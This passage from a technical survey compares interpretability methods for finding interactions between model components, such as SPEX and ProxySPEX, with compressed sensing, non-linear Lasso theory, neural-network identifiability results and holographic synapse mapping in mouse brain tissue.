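In all four runs, χ_c = χₐχ_b. The effect of c alone and the interaction between a and b therefore produce the same pattern in the data, and we can measure only the sum of their coefficients. Kang and colleagues call this aliasing. The linear model ½(a + b − c) fits all four runs exactly, but it is wrong about every component and implies that removing c helps.

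Now repeat the four runs with c switched the other way in each. This gives χ_c = −χₐχ_b, so the data contain the difference of the two coefficients instead of their sum. Both the sum and the difference are ¼, so the interaction has the coefficient ¼ and c has none. In this tiny case the eight runs cover every possible mask, so there is no saving, but with many components the same trick needs only a minute fraction of them. SPEX applies it as follows:

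1. Choose b random masks and run the model on all 2^b combinations of them, where combining two masks means switching off whatever exactly one of them switches off. A Fourier transform of the results gives 2^b sums, each containing many coefficients.
2. Because few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs with shifted copies of the masks, in which a fixed group of components is switched the other way. A shift reverses the sign of F(T) if T includes an odd number of components from the group. The pattern of signs over several shifts therefore works as a label for T.
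4. Choose the shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. A standard decoding algorithm then reads T from its label without a search, even if the smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
5. Fold the coefficients in three different random ways. Once a coefficient is known, subtract it from the sums that contain it in all three, which may leave another sum with only one large coefficient. Repeat until no more appear.

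The last step resembles CLEAN, which also subtracts each component it finds from everything that the component affects.

The total number of runs is about

C · 2^b · t · log₂N

where C is the number of foldings and t determines how many errors the code can correct. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. This gives roughly 25,000 runs for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs need only about 50% more runs.

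Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of components in T is at most t, so a pair can be decoded despite three wrong signs. They leave a theory of the whole algorithm to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. They report that the earlier algorithm that SPEX is based on failed on all of their problems.

For long inputs, SPEX predicted a model's output under new random masks up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. It is harder to check whether the interactions themselves are right. On questions that require facts from several documents, SPEX found many of the sentences that people marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these markings are a flat list. The markings can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it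 combined them correctly.

### The same aliasing in telescopes and experiments

Regularly spaced baselines fold the sky in the same way. In the eight-pixel example from the section on CLEAN, equally bright sources in pixels 0 and 4 contribute equally to the even-numbered Fourier components but with opposite signs to the odd-numbered ones, so the odd-numbered components are needed to tell the two pixels apart. Ryle's group did the equivalent of a shifted copy when they moved their dishes to intermediate positions.

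Astronomers generally treat such aliasing as a defect and avoid it by spacing antennas irregularly. SPEX uses it deliberately, because the regular structure makes fast decoding possible.

Statisticians have designed experiments around aliasing since the 1940s. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work to estimate pairwise interactions without assuming sparsity. Every mask has a partner with all its switches reversed. The effects of single components therefore cancel exactly from the pairwise estimates, so a strong component cannot be mistaken for a weak interaction. Some interactions can still be aliased with each other, but the probability is known. For up to 127 components and 256 runs, two pairs with no component in common are aliased in 1 out of 125 designs on average.

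Kim and colleagues tested CUBE on models of tabular data. The method would be hard to apply to a whole language model. For 1,024 attention heads, its smallest design has 4,096 runs, and each run turns off half of the heads on average.

### ProxySPEX: interactions that grow from their parts

Tens of thousands of runs take too much compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number with a second assumption, hierarchy, which means that an important interaction usually comes with important smaller ones among the same components. The redundant pair fits this pattern because the coefficients of χₐ and χ_b are as large as that of χₐχ_b.

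To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on two tasks, judging film reviews and matching captions to images, with 20 examples of each. They took each of the strongest interactions, removed one component at a time, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks in which each component has a 50% chance of being off. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They suit hierarchical functions because they split on one component at a time. For the redundant pair, a tree first splits on whether a is off and, if it is, then splits on whether b is off. A simple calculation converts the trained trees into Fourier coefficients, and for this tree it gives exactly the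 four coefficients above.

Butler and colleagues found in their tests that about 200 coefficients were enough. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains that ProxySPEX has to discard the rest before it refines its estimates because the number of coefficients in a tree can grow fourfold with each extra level of depth.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to predict the model's output equally well, but it does worse when a function is sparse without being hierarchical. For example, if accuracy falls only when exactly one of two heads is off, the function contains χₐχ_b but neither χₐ nor χ_b. Splitting on either head alone does not improve the prediction, so nothing favors either one for a tree's first split.

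Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to keep in Llama 3.1 8B when removing the others, based on history questions. They studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads, with 5,000 masks for each group. In early, middle and late layers, the heads ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy on new questions than those the Lasso chose. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers. This is evidence that a purely additive model misses real interactions between heads, at least when about half of the heads in a layer are off. However, they measured hierarchy only for inputs, so it remains an assumption for heads.

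### Comparing the two methods

Bair and colleagues argue that they do not need interactions to find a few important heads. They compared their method with ProxySPEX on GSM8K by removing the five heads that each selected:

| Method | Heads searched | Runs | Drop on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96, in layers 14–16 | 500 | 41.9 |
| Bair and colleagues | All 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 |
| Bair and colleagues | All 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 |

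The different search ranges make these results hard to interpret. Bair and colleagues searched more than ten times as many heads with fewer runs, which counts in favour of their method. But ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used for a group of this size. However, the three layers include both of the heads that matter most for GSM8K, so limiting the search to those layers excluded most of the wrong candidates in advance.

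Modelling interactions also helps little on this task, because two heads with large separate effects account for most of the damage. A more informative test would use the same heads and number of runs for both methods, and include pairs of heads known to back each other up.

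## Guarantees when the response is non-linear

CLEAN, maximum entropy and ℓ1 minimisation are non-linear methods, but the data they work on are linear in the sky brightness. If a second source appears in the sky, its visibilities add to those of the first. The recovery theorems in the earlier sections depend on this linearity, which some data, such as closure phases, lack.

The same distinction applies to networks. In the model h = Az, h is linear in z, even when a non-linear method such as a ReLU or a sparse optimiser estimates z from h. But if researchers observe only the output of a neuron or of a whole network, the measurements are non-linear in the unknown quantities.

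### One unit with an unknown response

In the simplest case, each measurement has the form

y = g(⟨a,x⟩)

Here x is the unknown list of N numbers, a is a known list called the probe, ⟨a,x⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and g is some function. For example, x could be the incoming weights of one neuron and g its activation function. Statisticians call this a single-index model (*The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements*, 2015).

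Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, asked what happens if we ignore g and apply the Lasso as if the data were linear. They assume that the entries of each probe are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. They also give x a length of 1, since g can absorb any other length. As the number of measurements grows, the Lasso's answer approaches μx, where

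μ = E[g(s)s]

and s is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1. (This μ is unrelated to the coherence.) The scale of x is lost, but its non-zero entries and their ratios are correct. We do not need to know g, which can have jumps or give the same output for different inputs.

We can see why by multiplying each measurement by the jth entry of its probe and averaging the results. With s = ⟨a,x⟩, the entry aⱼ splits into xⱼs and a remainder. The remainder is independent of s because the probe is Gaussian, so its contribution averages to zero, leaving xⱼE[g(s)s], which is μxⱼ.

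The part of g that a straight line cannot describe acts as noise. Let σ² be the average of (g(s) − μs)², and η² the average of (g(s) − μs)²s². For a k-sparse x and n measurements, Plan and Vershynin prove that, with high probability, the error is at most

C(σ√(k log(N/k)) + η)/√n

where C is an unknown constant. The number of measurements must be at least of order k log(N/k), as in the linear theory, and the limit on the ℓ1 norm must match that of μx. If g is linear and there is no noise, σ and η are zero and recovery is exact. Otherwise, halving the error takes four times as many measurements.

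| Function g | μ | σ | σ/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, g(s) = s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Sign (+1 or −1) | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 1 | – |

For ReLU, the product g(s)s is s² when s is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/2, half the average of s². For the sign function, the product is |s|, whose average is √(2/π). For the absolute value, the product is s|s|, whose average is 0 because its positive and negative values cancel.

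The last column shows the ratio of error to signal. It is smaller for the sign function than for ReLU, although the sign function gives only one bit per measurement. This is because ReLU's average output is not zero. Subtracting that average first leaves μ unchanged and lowers ReLU's ratio to 0.60.

A neuron that rarely activates is much harder to measure. If g(s) = ReLU(s − 2), only 2.3% of probes activate the neuron, and μ is 0.023. Even after subtracting the average output, the ratio is 3.2. Reducing the main error term to the same relative size therefore takes about 27 times as many measurements as it does for an ordinary ReLU.

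### When μ is zero

When the response is the absolute value, the Lasso's estimate shrinks towards zero however many measurements we take. The measurements still contain information about x, although x and −x give identical ones. Recovering x from the magnitudes of ⟨a,x⟩ alone is called phase retrieval, because the magnitude of a complex number omits its phase.

One approach is to square the measurements:

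y² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ

This is linear in the products xᵢxⱼ, so we can solve a linear problem for the products and then calculate x from them, up to its sign. This technique, called lifting, greatly increases the number of unknowns, since a list of 1,024 entries has 524,800 different products. *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors* (2017) considers this approach for non-linear functions on which the Lasso fails.

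For a function without jumps, μ is also the average slope of g over the probes. The slope of the absolute value is −1 for half the probes and +1 for the other half, so μ is 0. If we can add a known constant before the non-linearity, so that we measure |s + 1|, positive slopes become more common, μ rises to 0.68, and the Lasso works again.

### Many units and other probes

A network combines many units, and the single-index model has only one. Consider two small networks with inputs a₁ and a₂:

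y = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂)
y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂)

For the input (1, −1), the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0. But with Gaussian probes, the Lasso estimate approaches (½, ½) for both. In general, the estimate approaches the network's average slope with respect to each input. For one layer of hidden units, that slope is a weighted sum of all the units' incoming weights, so the estimate cannot separate the units, and units with opposite effects can cancel completely.

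Real probes are also rarely Gaussian. Plan and Vershynin allow the entries of a probe to be correlated, with a larger error, but the argument above requires the remainder to be independent of s, and for non-Gaussian probes it generally isn't. Suppose the entries are +1 or −1, as in a mask of switches, and we observe only the sign of ⟨a,x⟩. Then x = (1, 0) and x = (1, ½) always give the same result, because adding a₂/2 to a₁ never changes its sign, so no method can distinguish them. With Gaussian probes the signs would sometimes differ, so the two could be distinguished.

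### Can outputs determine a whole network?

We could ask whether a network's outputs determine all its weights, instead of estimating one list x. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that they do for tanh networks of any depth, under mild conditions. If we know the output for every possible input, we can determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the weights and biases.

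Two ambiguities remain. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output if their weights and biases move with them. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 10 neurons therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion.

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, outline the proof, using tanh(x/2) as the activation function:

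1. Treat the input t as a complex number. The function tanh(x/2) becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, x = ±πi, ±3πi and so on.
2. A first-layer neuron with weight w and bias θ becomes infinite wherever wt + θ equals one of these values. These points lie 2πi/w apart, so their spacing gives the weight and their position gives the bias, apart from the sign.
3. Near each such point, the input to a second-layer neuron grows without limit. The second-layer neuron therefore becomes infinite at endlessly many points that crowd together there.
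4. Each further layer adds another level of crowding. Counting the levels gives the depth, and working through them layer by layer gives the weights.

The original theorem excludes some special cases, such as weights of exactly zero. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) uses a later result by Vlačić and Bölcskei with weaker conditions. Every hidden neuron must have at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer may have incoming weights and biases that are the same or differ only by reversing all the signs. If two neurons had the same incoming weights and bias, the output would depend on the sum of their outgoing weights, not on each weight separately.

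ReLU networks divide the input space into regions in which the output is a linear function, so they need a different argument. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) studies the boundaries between these regions, where some neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat, and its position gives the neuron's weights up to scale. A deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses that of an earlier neuron, and the size of the bend gives the weight between them. Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries almost always determine the whole network if the boundaries of every two connected neurons cross.

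| Part of a network | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| tanh layer | Reordering neurons; reversing a neuron's signs |
| ReLU layer | Reordering neurons; multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c |
| Attention head | Changing the query and key matrices in ways that preserve their product |

Some ReLU networks have further ambiguities. For example, if a neuron is active only when a certain earlier neuron is off, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect. Rolnick and Körding show that such networks are not vanishingly rare.

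For deep networks with polynomial activation functions, identifiability can be established from pairs of consecutive layers. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) shows that if every such two-layer architecture is identifiable up to finitely many alternatives, so is the deep one.

### Finite queries, noise and depth

Grohs and Trödler show that exact outputs at 2P + 1 randomly chosen inputs are enough to distinguish any two different tanh networks with P weights and biases each. A pair of networks has 2P parameters in total, and each additional input rules out more pairs of different networks that agree on all the inputs so far. After 2P + 1 inputs, no such pair is left.

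*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to other smooth (strictly, analytic) activation functions, but shows that no finite set of inputs works for all ReLU networks. Three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow tent-shaped function that is zero everywhere except between two neighbouring inputs. This function is like an invisible distribution because it changes none of the measurements. With enough random inputs, however, any ReLU network that matches all the outputs is probably close to the true one on average. The number needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the depth.

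Noise matters much more. Grohs and Trödler prove that small errors in a tanh network's outputs grow by a factor of at most 1/δ in the reconstructed function, but δ depends on the networks and inputs considered and can be tiny. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) gives an extreme example, using networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers, a width of 45, and weights no larger than 2. Such a network has 21,466 parameters, so exact outputs at 42,933 inputs determine it. But if the device rounds outputs smaller than 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero, even 10⁷¹ inputs cannot guarantee an error below 0.49.

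The hard cases are networks whose output is close to zero everywhere except in one tiny region. Repeated tanh layers shrink the region and weaken the output around it until that output falls below the rounding limit, so a search that misses the region finds only zeros. Every method can still fail after testing a number of inputs that grows exponentially with depth.

These are worst cases, and many networks may be easier to reconstruct. Rolnick and Körding accurately recovered the first layers of small trained networks from exact outputs, but they acknowledge that their method would fail if noise were added to the outputs.

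Even when the data determine the network, finding it can take too long. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers from random Gaussian inputs takes more than polynomial time, assuming a problem used in cryptography is hard. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard algorithms converge to the right tanh network, but only if they start close enough to it.

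Access to the hidden activations removes most of these difficulties. If we know what enters and leaves a layer, and its activation function is one-to-one, we can invert the function and solve linear equations for the weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all networks, the number of inputs then only has to exceed the network's greatest width. For the 12-layer example, 46 exact measurements would be enough instead of 42,933.

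Researchers studying an open model can also read its weights directly. But these theorems are about identifying neurons, not features, so they don't show whether the dictionary A is unique.

### Mapping synapses by stimulating groups of neurons

Neuroscientists have tested compressed sensing on living circuits with a non-linear response, to find which of several hundred neurons synapse onto a particular neuron, and how strongly. The usual method stimulates the candidates one at a time. *Multiphoton Neurophotonics*, a review, explains that most of these trials produce no response because connections are sparse, and that stimulating several neurons together is more efficient. Earlier studies, such as *Compressive sensing of functional connectivity maps from patterned optogenetic stimulation* (Navarro and Oweiss, 2023), used simulated circuits.

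In *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025) carried it out in slices of mouse brain. They made the candidate neurons sensitive to light, used holograms to illuminate ten chosen neurons at a time, and recorded the electric current in the receiving neuron. In the linear model, x lists the connection strengths, y lists the currents, and each row of M marks the neurons that one hologram targets.

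However, a targeted neuron does not always fire, and sometimes it fires without passing on a signal. The true rows of M are therefore partly unknown, and each neuron's response to light is non-linear. In simulations, a standard compressed-sensing algorithm averaged over the failures and underestimated the connections. Triplett and colleagues instead alternated between estimating which neurons had fired and how strong their connections were. They also varied the laser power, and rejected a candidate neuron if it appeared to fire less often under stronger light. A separate neural network isolated the response to each stimulus, so they could stimulate 30 times a second without waiting for the current to settle.

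To check the results, they randomly mixed single-neuron trials with ten-neuron trials in the same experiment and made a separate map from each set. Across 14 experiments with 2,619 candidates, connection strengths in the two maps agreed with an average R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. On average, 95% of the connections in the ten-neuron map also appeared in the single-neuron map, and the ten-neuron map included 84% of those in the single-neuron map.

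| Method | Stimulation time per neuron |
|---|---|
| Groups of ten, new software | Less than 0.2 seconds |
| One at a time, new software | 0.8 seconds |
| One at a time, earlier software | 1.1 seconds |

These are the times each method needed to reach an R² of 0.9 with its own final map. Stimulating groups saved about three-quarters of the time, and the new software increased the saving to more than four-fifths. The paper's claim of a tenfold or greater speed-up comes from simulations. In one with 1,000 candidates, stimulating groups of 20 took 30 seconds to reach an accuracy that took the earlier method more than 30 minutes.

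The experiments above mapped connections from a type of inhibitory neuron with strong synapses. For three other combinations of cell types, the two maps agreed less closely, with an average R² of 0.39 to 0.60.

An error in the software could affect both maps, so Triplett and colleagues made two further checks. In four pairs of neurons, they used a second electrode to record directly when the stimulated neuron fired, and found that the software's estimates were about as accurate for groups as for single neurons. They also predicted the responses to groups left out of the analysis, with an average R² of 0.71. Strong inhibition among the stimulated neurons would have stopped their effects from adding up. The team expected such inhibition to produce a systematic error in the predictions, but found none.

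The single-neuron check was possible because the researchers knew where every candidate was before the experiment began, could stimulate each one separately in the same tissue and session, and had few enough candidates to test them all. Interpretability researchers can likewise switch off each attention head separately, but they cannot activate a feature by itself until they have found its direction.
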